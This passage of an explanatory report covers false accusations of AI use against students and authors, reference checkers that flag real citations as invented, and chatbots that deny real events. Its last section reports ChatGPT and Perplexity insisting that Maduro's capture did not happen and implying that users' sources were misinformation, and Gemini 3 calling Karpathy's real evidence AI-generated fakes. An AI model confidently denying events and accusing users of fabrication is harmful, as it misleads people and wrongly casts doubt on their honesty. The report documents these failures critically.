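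Marber did not decide how accurate Turnitin is, whether a university may rely on it, or who wrote the essay. CBS News therefore overstated the ruling when it reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI to cheat. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the words "completely false" to the judge, but they are Newby's description of the charge. A university with the same Turnitin score could reach the same conclusion, and a court might well uphold it if the university had weighed the student's evidence and offered a real appeal.

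American courts have historically been reluctant to overturn such findings, as Plagiarism Today notes. Schools have won other AI cases. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) describes the case of Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in 2025, relying on GPTZero and on the judgment of faculty who had read his preliminary exam. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. His separate federal suit had already failed, though he may file it again. In *Harris v. Hingham*, a federal case about a Massachusetts school, the court refused in November 2024 to raise a pupil's grade or remove his detention, finding that the school had "reasonably concluded" that he broke its policy.

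### The Yale and Michigan suits

Yale's case against Thierry Rignol, a student on its executive MBA programme, rests on more than an AI detector's output. In spring 2024 he took a four-hour, open-book final exam that prohibited the internet and AI tools. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) summarises both sides' accounts. A teaching assistant picked out only Rignol's exam from the 72, partly because it was so long. One of the professors then said that GPTZero had rated several answers as likely to be AI-written, that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's response to the same question, and that Rignol had done relatively badly where AI helped least. The teaching team also doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but did not test this.

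These observations support one another less than they seem to, because long answers in formal, well-organised prose might make an assistant suspicious, raise a detector's score and resemble ChatGPT's output. To interpret the overlap, Yale would need to know how closely the other 71 students' answers matched ChatGPT's. The weak answer is a more independent clue, but most students do worse on some questions than on others.

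Rignol says that he wrote the answers himself and that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers like him. Recent evidence for such a bias is weak, but most of it comes from polished admissions essays and may not apply to a timed exam. He also alleges discrimination based on his national origin, according to the Yale Daily News, and claims that Yale wanted to punish him for his conservative political views.

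Much of the dispute is about the file behind Rignol's exam PDF. Yale says that it repeatedly asked him for the Microsoft Word document in August 2024. At the hearing on 8 November, he said he had no Word document because he had written the answers in Apple Pages, and he sent the Pages file an hour after the hearing. When the committee asked to examine his laptop, he asked whether the following week would work. That evening the committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming" during the investigation, and Yale suspended him for a year on that finding. Later in November, the committee also decided that he had broken the exam rules, for which it gave him an F in the course.

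He sued Yale in February 2025. In March a federal judge allowed Yale to examine his laptop and other devices (Keller, 2025, *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe*). In May the judge refused to reinstate him while the case continued, reasoning that reinstatement would neither exonerate him nor prevent disclosure of the suspension (Law360, 2025, *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case*). In November she paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the suit (Steele, 2025, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*). By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and seemed far from trial. At one hearing a judge asked whether a cooperative person wouldn't simply have told Yale that he had used Pages.

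The University of Michigan found that a student, suing as Jane Doe, had used AI without permission on papers for a Great Books course. It put her on disciplinary probation and told her to write a 1,000-word reflective essay. She has an anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder. Her lawyers say that these can cause distress under oral questioning and produce a "formal tone, meticulous structure, stylistic consistency," according to LegalReader's *UMich Student Files Lawsuit After Professor Raises AI Plagiarism Concerns* (2026). They allege that the university overruled her proof that she had not used AI and left her accuser in charge of her grades and remedial work. She also says that it denied her disability accommodations during the appeal, according to GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation*.

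The Independent's *University of Michigan student accused of using AI for college papers sues* quotes the student's lawyers as saying that the accusations relied heavily on subjective judgments of her style and on "self-confirming" comparisons with AI output. No detector score is central to her complaint. Such comparisons can be misleading because if an instructor gives a chatbot a student's own thesis and outline, the result will probably resemble the student's essay whether or not the student used AI.

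Doe filed the suit on 9 February 2026 under two disability discrimination laws and the constitutional right to due process. On 28 July Judge Laurie Michelson refused to let her proceed under a pseudonym, according to Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026). The ruling did not address whether she had used AI or whether the university had discriminated against her.

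Her claim about style is plausible but hard to assess. Chambers and Kelley found only a small difference for autism forums and did not examine anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. A court could find, without deciding who wrote the papers, that the university failed to accommodate her disabilities.

### Why a flag is hard to disprove

In a disciplinary case, the accuser normally has the burden of proof, so a student should win if the evidence is evenly balanced. Adelphi's conduct code, for example, required a preponderance of the relevant information. In practice, a flag can shift this burden to the student, as Oelze's remark about Adelphi's default suggests.

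Plagiarism software gives an accused student more evidence to respond to than an AI detector does, because it finds a matching source. The student and teacher can compare the two passages and argue about whether the match is a quotation, a common phrase or a copied paragraph. A chatbot usually composes new text, so there is no original to find. Jonathan Bailey, founder of the consultancy CopyByte, called detectors "black boxes" for this reason in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*. The student receives a percentage and has to prove that they didn't use a chatbot.

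Even the people involved can confuse plagiarism matches with AI scores. Newby's family said the software had found similarities between his essay and material on the web, but that these were only his list of citations, according to ABC7 New York's *Adelphi student sues university over allegations he used AI to write essay*. That would explain a plagiarism match, but it does not explain a 100% AI score.

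Favourable results from other detectors are weak evidence, because the accused can choose which results to report. Dozens of detectors are available, according to the University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors*. If ten detectors each missed 20% of machine-written essays independently, a student who had used AI would have an 89% chance of finding at least one that classified the essay as human-written. An accuser can search for an unfavourable result in the same way. Newby's two results deserved consideration, as Marber held, but they could not prove who wrote the essay.

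Drafts and version history are better evidence. A word processor that saves a document's history can show when each passage appeared, whether it was added all at once and how the writer revised it. In the earlier example, a flagged essay had a 48% chance of being machine-written. If 80% of honest students can produce a convincing history and 10% of those who used AI can fake one, that probability falls to about 10% for a student who produces one and rises to about 80% for a student who can't. One in five honest students would still be unable to produce one.

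As these invented figures illustrate, asking for drafts helps most honest students but can badly hurt the rest, who may have written on paper, used a program that keeps no history or deleted old versions. A student can also fake a draft history by retyping a chatbot's essay with a few pauses and corrections. A block of pasted text proves little, because many people move paragraphs between files.

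Oral questioning tests whether students understand what they submitted. A university has good reason to doubt that a student wrote an essay if they can't explain its argument. But a student who used AI may have studied the essay well enough to explain it, and an honest student may freeze, which Doe says her disability makes likely. A supervised writing sample can also mislead, because people write differently under time pressure. Newby had also worked with a tutor, so his unaided writing would probably differ from the essay even if every idea was his.

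### Accusations against authors

Publishers and literary agents can abandon a book without a hearing. In November 2026 the agent Sara O'Keefe told colleagues in a letter, which Kathleen Schmidt posted on Substack, that she had stopped representing Kathryn O'Connor Mertens and would unwind the deals for her first novel, *Wild Horse Country*. O'Keefe had asked O'Connor Mertens about AI before signing her and had run portions of the novel through detectors from Grammarly and Winston AI, both of which classified them as human. A British publisher then reported a worrying result from Pangram, another detector. O'Connor Mertens supplied eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, and said she had used only Grammarly's punctuation, grammar and formatting tools. O'Keefe dropped her the same day. O'Connor Mertens has publicly denied using AI to write the book, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies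 allegations she used AI to write book*.

Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the novel if two other detectors did not. The other two may have missed AI text that Pangram caught, a serious possibility because Pangram very rarely flagged human writing in independent tests. But those tests used text that people had written without AI assistance, and O'Connor Mertens admits to using an editing tool, which may have affected the result if it did more than light correction. O'Keefe's letter doesn't include the share of the novel that Pangram flagged or the verdict it returned. Judging the case would require both, and a comparison of the flagged passages in all eleven drafts.

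Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas, lost a book deal in July 2026. Fourteen publishers had competed for his first crime novel, and Macmillan's Minotaur Books had won with a two-book offer reported at $2.4 million, according to *Guilty Until Proven Human* (SmarterArticles, 2026). *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (Duke, 2026) reports that an editor accused him of using AI to write portions of the novel. Falade says that the story, characters and voice are his own and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. His agents withdrew the manuscript, saying that they had questioned him about AI during the submission and could no longer substantiate his answers because parts of his account had changed. A changed account is a fair reason for an agent to lose confidence in a client, but it doesn't show which passages, if any, AI wrote.

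Quebec author Thélyson Orélien's first novel, *C'était ça ou mourir*, was a prize-winning bestseller when allegations of AI use began to circulate. *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards to losing his publisher* (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026) reports that his publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him on 21 October 2026 over what it called evidence that he had used AI to write the book. According to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026), an outside analysis had found AI-related markers in the metadata of some files, but Boréal could not establish exactly how he had used AI. Metadata are harder to dismiss than a judgment about style because they record something about how a file was made. But a marker may not show whether AI drafted a chapter or checked its spelling. Orélien says he began the book in 2017, five years before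 ChatGPT. Even if that is true, a file from a late round of editing could carry such a marker.

Readers can start an accusation without any software. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl*, and Jane Friedman, who writes about publishing, said the first evidence in that case came from people analysing the text. She added that most authors and writers' organisations do not trust detectors.

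### What an accusation costs

The ruling came more than 14 months after Newby received a zero on his essay. Rignol, who paid Yale $208,500 in tuition, was suspended for a year and has spent longer than that in court. He says the suspension took away his chance to graduate with his classmates and at the top of his class. ClickOnDetroit's *University of Michigan sued by student accused of using AI* (2026) reported that Doe received a "no record" grade for her course, and her lawyers say the university prevented her from graduating.

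Going to court can also make the accusation more public. The Yale student first sued anonymously, but the judge ruled that potential humiliation did not justify anonymity, according to Poets & Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. Michelson gave a similar answer to Doe, who feared for her future career as a physician. Students who ask a federal court to clear them may therefore have to be named permanently in a public record of the accusation.

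An accusation can cause distress even when the formal penalty is small. Newby described sleepless nights. Another autistic student, Olmsted, told Davalos and Yin (*Do AI Detectors Work*) that her accusation felt like a "punch in the gut". Her teacher told her that software had flagged her writing at least once before. If she wrote the work herself, as she says, both flags may have come from the same habits of style.

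The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted* reports that authors worry about false accusations and that some have changed their style to sound less like AI. The Guild ran five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2022 or earlier. Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised them as human, while some others got every article wrong, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. Authors who don't know which detector an editor will use have some reason to be cautious, but the errors of the worst detectors are a poor reason to give up a plain style.

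### The case for pursuing suspected AI use

Universities that ignore AI use also treat honest students unfairly. If grades determine class rank, scholarships or admission to further study, every student who submits a chatbot's work undetected puts those who did their own at a disadvantage. Employers and patients are harmed too if a graduate never learned what the degree certifies. HEPI reports that 12% of British undergraduates put AI text straight into their work, which suggests that the problem is common. In the United States, Anderson, a journalist whose wife is a professor, writes in *When caught cheating in college, don't apologize with AI* (2025) that students now routinely submit AI-generated papers, even when asked for personal reflections.

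Some students flagged by an unreliable method did use AI, as one in the Texas A&M University-Commerce class admitted. News coverage can obscure this. US privacy law limits what a university may disclose about a student, so early reports of a lawsuit often rely on the plaintiff's version, and students who used AI and accepted a penalty rarely make the news. Reported cases can therefore show how procedures fail, but not what share of accusations are false.

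### What institutions do with a flag

Policies range from treating a detector's score as sufficient proof to not using detectors at all. Keith Altman, a lawyer who has represented accused students, told the ABA Journal that institutions still penalize students based solely on detector results. The University at Buffalo's policy requires additional evidence. The law firm Steptoe's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education* advises institutions to treat a flag as a reason to investigate and to look at drafts, oral exams or supervised writing.

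There is little direct evidence of how these policies change the number of false findings, but a calculation can illustrate the effect of investigating flags before punishing anyone. In the earlier example with a 1% base rate, a university that punished every flag would punish nine students who used AI and about ten honest ones. If it investigated first, and cleared 90% of the honest students and 30% of those who used AI, it would punish about one honest student and six who used AI. The other nine honest students would still go through an investigation, so its tone and length matter.

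Switching detectors off removes both false and correct flags. Instructors can still accuse students based on their own impression of a text, as Doe says hers did, or turn to less accurate free websites. A ban makes more sense when a university also moves important assessments into supervised rooms or adds oral exams, so that less depends on judging unsupervised work. Those changes take staff time, and timed exams don't test the same skills as a long essay.

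The newsletter platform Substack has tried to detect AI use without punishing it. When it introduced an AI-detection tool, some of its writers called it a witch hunt. One objected that detectors wrongly flag non-native and neurodivergent writers and replace dialogue with suspicion. A company spokesperson told 404 Media (*Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a Witch Hunt*) that the tool was meant to inform readers, not to penalise AI-assisted writing, and did not affect how readers find posts. Substack also invited writers to add a statement about how they work. This approach avoids a formal penalty, but a mistaken public label could still drive away a writer's subscribers.

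An appeal can correct an instructor's mistake. Wallace (2026) reported in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown had an F overturned on appeal. For an appeal to work, someone other than the original decision-maker has to re-examine the evidence and be willing to change the result. The same is true of the conversation that many policies now recommend. Oelze talked to Newby before reporting him, but he had already given the essay a zero.

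## Reference checkers that report real citations as invented

Reference-checking software often fails to find works that exist, and some of it then labels them as invented. This happens even though invented references should be much easier to detect than machine-written prose, since anyone can try to look up the work a reference names, while an essay's reader has no independent way to find out who wrote it.

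The checkers respond to a real problem, since language models sometimes make up references when asked for sources, and some authors have copied these into their papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology, and confirmed at least one non-existent reference in 20 papers from 2024 and in 275 from 2025. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPTZero, which sells a reference checker as well as its AI-writing detector, found 100 invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers it scanned from those accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

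Invented references are still rare. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises estimates by Zhao and colleagues for 2025, which range from 0.21% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN, a repository used mostly by social scientists. Zhao's team counted the references that matched no database record and subtracted the share that already failed to match before language models came into use. This allows for real works missing from the databases, but it gives only a total, so a checker can't use this method to decide whether a particular unmatched reference is invented.

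### How a checker reaches a verdict

A typical checker extracts the reference list from a file, splits each reference into fields such as title and authors, searches scholarly databases, compares the reference with the closest record and applies a threshold to decide whether they match. A problem at any of these steps can cause the checker to report a real work as invented.

Extraction is hard because a PDF records where characters sit on a page, not where one reference ends and the next begins. Spaces disappear, and lists break off at the end of a page. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested a free checker called Hallucinator on PDFs and on BibTeX files, which store references as labelled fields. It flagged 17% of the real citations it read from PDFs (99 of 579) but only 3% of those from BibTeX (31 of 1,023).

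Splitting a reference into fields introduces further errors. In the same study, a parser built on fixed rules identified the authors correctly in 86% of cases, and adding a language model raised this to 98%. The AtomGPT checker, which Neralla and colleagues evaluated, also uses a language model for this step, but a second run on the same reference can produce different fields and occasionally a different verdict.

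The databases also often lack theses, technical reports and workshop papers, as İlter notes, and an older book may have no digital identifier to search for. A search can fail temporarily because databases limit how many queries a program may send. If AtomGPT's database rejects a query, the reference scores zero, just as it would if nothing like it existed.

Even when a checker finds a record, the record may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors appeared not to match the records of the ACM Digital Library, a large computing archive. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the archive's stored copy was damaged. In one copy, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

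Many checkers compare titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title and subtracting the result from 1. Sakai and colleagues give the example of a paper that cited "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", a title that the search engine Semantic Scholar had cut short. The real title continues with "language generation tasks". The missing part is 26 of 86 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 26/86, or 70%. Sakai's team treated anything below 90% as possibly non-existent and checked it by hand. A real preprint can also score below 90% if its authors later renamed it.

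Some checkers combine several fields into one score. With title, author and journal similarities *t*, *a* and *j*, each from 0 to 100, AtomGPT computes

S = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*

The checker labels a reference "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. If it finds no journal, it uses the title score in place of the journal score. If a shortened title scores 70, all the authors match and no journal is found, the reference gets 42 points for the title, 25 for the authors and 10.5 for the journal. The total is 77.5, which is "partial". If extraction also garbles the authors' names so that none match, the total drops to 52.5, and the checker labels a real paper "likely hallucinated".

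A checker can label a citation invalid when it has only failed to find it. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reviewer uploaded one of his own appellate briefs after adding a couple of fake citations. The checker caught the fakes but also marked as invalid a number of citations that he knew were valid. It relied on CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Vaquill AI's *CourtListener Citation Lookup API* says that CourtListener's lookup service has a specific code for a valid citation that it could not look up. If a checker displays this result as "invalid", it reports a gap in the database as a fault in the citation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* explains that such gaps are common because many opinions are available only from the paid services Westlaw and Lexis, and some are not even there.

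### İlter's audit and its correction

In January 2026 İlter published the first version of an automated audit of 50 survey papers about language models. It reported that 939 of 5,514 citations, or 17.0%, led to no identifiable work. İlter called this an "equilibrium of decay" and argued that the true figure was probably higher. A reader then asked how the 17.0% fitted with the paper's breakdown of the failures, since that breakdown attributed 78.5% of the "phantoms" to the software's parsing mistakes. İlter rechecked the data and published a correction in November.

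One cause was the rule for recognising a DOI, the permanent identifier that most journal articles carry. The rule allowed further letters, dots and slashes after a complete DOI. When PDF extraction dropped a space, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI, looked up the result and found nothing. Of 154 citations that version 1 had classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached in this way and 33 had lost part of the DOI. Another 208 phantoms matched no reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

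The remaining 731 phantoms corresponded to actual references. The new audit automatically confirmed 652 of them as the cited work. Another 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, sources such as web pages, or references that the audit could not check. İlter reviewed the last 37 by hand and found that none was invented.

For the new audit, İlter read the reference lists from the source files used to typeset the papers instead of from PDFs. The program searched four databases and recorded a failed lookup as "not checked" instead of "not found". It found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.25%. Eleven of them were in just two papers. Version 1 had missed all 13, and all of its accusations were false. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which it had extracted no citations, and none of the citations it did extract matched the other four.

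The automatic verdicts were unreliable even with clean input. The new audit's first pass flagged 49 references, of which only 5 (10%) were invented. It missed eight other inventions because their titles resembled those of real works, which put them among 277 partial matches. If İlter had also counted every partial match as a flag, the first pass would have caught all 13 inventions, but only 4% of its 326 flags would have been right.

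The corrected figure also has weaknesses. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts on those 326 references and İlter reviewed them, but no second person checked them independently. More seriously, the first pass compared titles but not authors, so it would have accepted a reference with a real title and invented authors, and the true rate may be above 0.14%. But for the original 17% to be right, the audit would have to have missed more than a hundred invented references for each one it found.

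### Invented references made from real ones

İlter calls nine of the 13 inventions chimeric references. Their parts are plausible and come partly from real publications, but together they describe a publication that does not exist. One cited Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with its correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv, but with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A checker that only looks up the identifier will find a real paper and may approve the reference.

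*Testing Our Foundations* found the same pattern in computing education. Of the 30 invented references it confirmed, 17 had a real title but at least some false authors. İlter's first pass would have accepted one that gave the correct title, venue and DOI of a paper about AI-generated code but named three prominent researchers who had not written it.

Checking the authors exposes many fakes, but not all. When Neralla and colleagues ran AtomGPT on the 100 invented NeurIPS citations, the average title score was 62 out of 100, but the average author score was only 8. AtomGPT still marked six of the fakes as verified. For two of these, it had failed to extract any authors and used the title score instead, so a high title score was enough to pass.

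Many references to real works also have mismatched authors. İlter's second pass found 67 references with a title similar or identical to a real one but different authors, and only four were invented. Of the 828 references with author mismatches in *Testing Our Foundations*, at most 30 were invented. Writers leave out co-authors, shorten long lists in unusual ways and cite committee reports under several names. Li and colleagues add that the same person may appear as Kate in a reference and Katherine in a database. Giving authors more weight would catch more chimeric references, but it would also flag more real ones as invented.

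Databases can even list works that do not exist. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, supposedly presented at ACL 2024, that more than one later paper cited. A checker that relies on Google Scholar would accept this reference but might reject a real thesis that Google Scholar had never indexed.

### How often current checkers are wrong

Two 2026 comparisons included real references as well as invented ones, so they can measure false accusations. Badalova and Mayr used 71 correct references and 33 faulty ones from three documents. Li and colleagues made about 2,400 test citations by altering or reformatting real ones. The table shows their results for PDFs. It includes CiteTracer, the checker they developed, and three chatbots that newer versions have since replaced.

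| Test | Checker | Real references flagged | Invented or faulty references caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badalova and Mayr | HalluCiteChecker | 28% | 55% |
| | Hallucinator | 39% | 88% |
| | CheckIfExist | 48% | 94% |
| | RefChecker | 51% | 97% |
| | HalRef | 75% | 73% |
| Li and colleagues | Claude 4.7 Opus | 2% | 80% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 5% | 90% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 58% |
| | CiteTracer | 7% | 99.8% |
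| | Hallucinator | 17% | 27% |
| | GPTZero | 37% | 67% |

Badalova and Mayr's alarming rates probably overstate how often these tools call a real work invented. Their faulty references included real works with a wrong venue or DOI, and a flag could be a warning about such an error. The sample is also small. HalRef still flagged correct references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless in this test. It is designed for papers in ACL's format, which may explain some of its errors.

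The test by Li and colleagues probably understates how often most tools report real citations as invented. Its real citations came from databases such as DBLP and Crossref, which checkers search, so it left out the unindexed reports and theses that cause many false accusations. CiteTracer called 69 of the 1,015 real citations hallucinated, or 6.8%. The paper also gives a much lower false-positive rate for CiteTracer, 0.6%, but that figure is an average over six types of error, each counted separately.

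GPTZero's 37% looks too high for its normal use. GPTZero reports that it scanned 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another machine-learning conference, and flagged 90. If it had wrongly flagged a third of all real references, it would have flagged almost every paper. The two tests may have counted different verdicts as flags. But people confirmed an invented citation in only 50 of the 90, so 44% of the flagged papers were flagged wrongly.

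Even a low error rate adds up over a whole reference list. Papers in Sakai's collection cite a median of 39 works. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of real references and its errors are independent, 55% of papers with 39 real references will get at least one false flag. At 6.8%, 94% will. Given Claude's results in the table and Zhao's estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv are invented, only about 14% of flags would be correct.

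Several flagged citations in one paper are stronger evidence of invention than a single flag. Sakai's automatic search flagged 2,950 papers, and a manual check confirmed an invented reference in 295. The check confirmed one in 5% of papers with one flagged citation, 77% of those with four or more, and all ten papers with nine or more. Isolated flags mostly came from extraction errors and imperfect title matching. This pattern depends on reasonably good extraction, though. The first version of İlter's checker reported an average of 28 phantom references for each paper it could read, and none was invented.

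Some evaluations include no real references, so they can't measure false accusations. AtomGPT's main result is that it declined to verify 94 of the 100 invented NeurIPS citations. As Neralla and colleagues acknowledge, a tool that flagged every citation would have scored 100. CiteTracer's 97.1% detection rate on 957 citations from rejected conference papers has the same limitation. These tests may also make detection look too easy, because they contain only fakes that somebody had already noticed. GPTZero's checker had found all 100 NeurIPS citations.

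### What conferences and journals do with a flag

Conferences have moved quickly from warnings to penalties. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without full review. It uses AI-detection software to find suspicious papers, but because the software can be wrong, ICLR acts only after a senior researcher who oversees reviewing has checked the paper. Li and colleagues count 647 submissions that ICLR 2026 rejected for fabricated references.

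ACL went further and rejected more than 100 papers that it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. An automated system flagged possible problems in the final versions, and senior organisers reviewed every flagged citation. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. ACL's statement doesn't mention any chance for them to respond before the decision, although an author accused of inventing a real reference can often settle the matter by sending a copy of the work.

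EMNLP 2026 arranged for GPTZero to screen every reference in every submission, with senior organisers checking the flags. A paper with "any unverifiable reference" may be rejected, and all its authors may be barred from submitting to the 2026 and 2027 conferences. This wording is risky because a real technical report can be unverifiable if no database lists it and its web page has disappeared. Applying the rule fairly would require evidence that the work doesn't exist, such as a conference programme that lists a different paper on the cited pages.

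Other organisations are less settled. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2026) says NeurIPS's board seemed unsure what to do about its 53 affected papers, and asks whether such papers should be corrected or retracted. The computing society ACM says problems caused by AI use may lead to retraction. ArXiv has proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references, and one journal doesn't let them resubmit the same work, as *Testing Our Foundations* reports.

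Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties. They argue that authors may have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager in good faith, and that conferences should offer checking tools before submission and ask for corrections. ACL published this argument at the same conference from which it had removed more than 100 papers. The conference's organisers maintain that authors must confirm every source they cite, regardless of who or what made the mistake. That standard is reasonable when a cited work doesn't exist, since an author who had tried to read it would have found out, but it doesn't justify penalising an author because a checker failed to find a real work.

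### What courts do

A judge who suspects an invented citation usually gives the lawyer a chance to answer by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a penalty. *Is it OK if “Actual Authorities” Support the “Bogus” Proposition Set Out* (Berman, 2026) describes such an order in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees in which both sides had filed invented citations. On 8 June 2026 the judge removed all four lawyers from the case. She also barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in that federal district for two years, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Five days earlier, a federal appeals court had suspended two immigration lawyers in another case.

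Courts increasingly expect lawyers to check that the authorities they cite exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require this verification in filings. Courts also want lawyers to check their opponents' citations. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not pointed out the fabrications, according to ABA Journal. In another case, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court told all parties that it expected them to report such errors.

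These incentives should expose more invented cases, but they also encourage lawyers to accuse opponents of inventing a case because a search failed to find it. Judges can face the same uncertainty. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered a lawyer to explain a "seemingly nonexistent" case after he found it neither on Westlaw nor in his court's electronic docket. Westlaw is far more complete than a free database, so his failed search was better evidence than a checker's flag, but it didn't prove the case was invented. He gave her ten days to reply, and the report appeared the day after the order, so it doesn't show whether the case was real.

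There seems to be no documented case of a court punishing a lawyer, or a conference rejecting a paper, over a citation that later proved to be real. Such mistakes may be rare, because people usually check the flags before imposing a penalty. They may also go unnoticed. A lawyer who cited a real opinion can file a copy in answer to the judge's order, which leaves a public record of the mistake. But conferences usually keep their correspondence with rejected authors private, so a researcher could be wrongly accused without anyone else finding out, whether or not the error is corrected.

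## Chatbots that deny real events and call the user's evidence fake

A chatbot with no record of an event may tell the user that it didn't happen, much as a faulty reference checker rejects a real citation it can't find. The chatbot also gives reasons, and it may call the user's proof fake. In the two best-known cases, ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that the United States had captured Nicolás Maduro, and Google's Gemini 3 argued with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about what year it was.

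### The capture of Maduro

On 3 January 2026, hours after the raid on Caracas, Wired's executive editor, Brian Barrett, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and, as Marcus (2026) recounts in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, a search service built on language models, answered that there had been no invasion and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". It added that if the user was seeing sensational claims, "they likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right.

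Both wrong answers were denials, and Perplexity's came close to an accusation, since it suggested that the user's sources had made the story up. CJR objected to this suggestion in particular because it could persuade people who had read accurate news that someone was manipulating them.

Some suspicion was reasonable that day. PolitiFact found many fake pictures of the aftermath. One showed soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, and an X user said he had made it with AI. In the authentic images, the agents with Maduro weren't in fatigues. A chatbot would have been right to call that picture fake, but a fake picture of an event is very weak evidence that the event didn't happen.

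### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before Google released it on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reprints his account. Gemini wouldn't accept that it was 2025 and "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he showed it articles and images from that year, it called them all fake and accused him of producing them with generative AI. As evidence, it listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails.

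Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. It also apologised, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

He told this as a funny story, and it may not be typical of what Google's customers saw. He thought he was using an early version with an out-of-date system prompt, which is the text a company places before the user's first message. If that prompt gave an old date, it could explain why Gemini rejected the date he gave. But people who used the released version soon reported that Gemini expressed similar doubts, even when the system prompt gave the correct date.

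### The knowledge cutoff and the decision to search

Any model is already out of date when it is released. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists training data cutoffs of September 2024 for GPT-5 and January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro. Each model was therefore about ten months out of date at release. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used also had a September 2024 cutoff, so it was 15 months out of date when the raid happened.

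A training cutoff explains why a model lacks information about an event, but not why it denies that the event happened. A model with old data could just as well respond that it can't tell. Anthropic's published instructions for Claude include this approach for when a user mentions something that may have happened after the cutoff. xAI's published instructions for Grok include the line "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." Suzgun and colleagues quote both but caution that they can't tell how much such instructions affect accuracy.

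The cutoff also can't explain why only some chatbots failed. No model's training data included a raid from a few hours earlier, yet Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. CJR reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked ChatGPT Wired's question again on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so something other than its training data must have changed.

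The Tow Center attributes these denials to search routing. Searching the web costs money and slows down the answer, so most chatbots don't do it for every question. An automated router uses the question and its context to determine whether the model's own knowledge is enough. If the router triggers a search, the model receives the results before it writes its answer. Otherwise, it has only its old training data.

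Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, no longer saw the error, and concluded that OpenAI had apparently patched it. This re-test doesn't prove that the router was at fault, because the router may have made a different choice the second time or OpenAI's staff may have intervened. A lack of news coverage is less likely to have caused the error, since other chatbots found the story that same morning. In any of these cases, ChatGPT could have answered correctly without newer training data.

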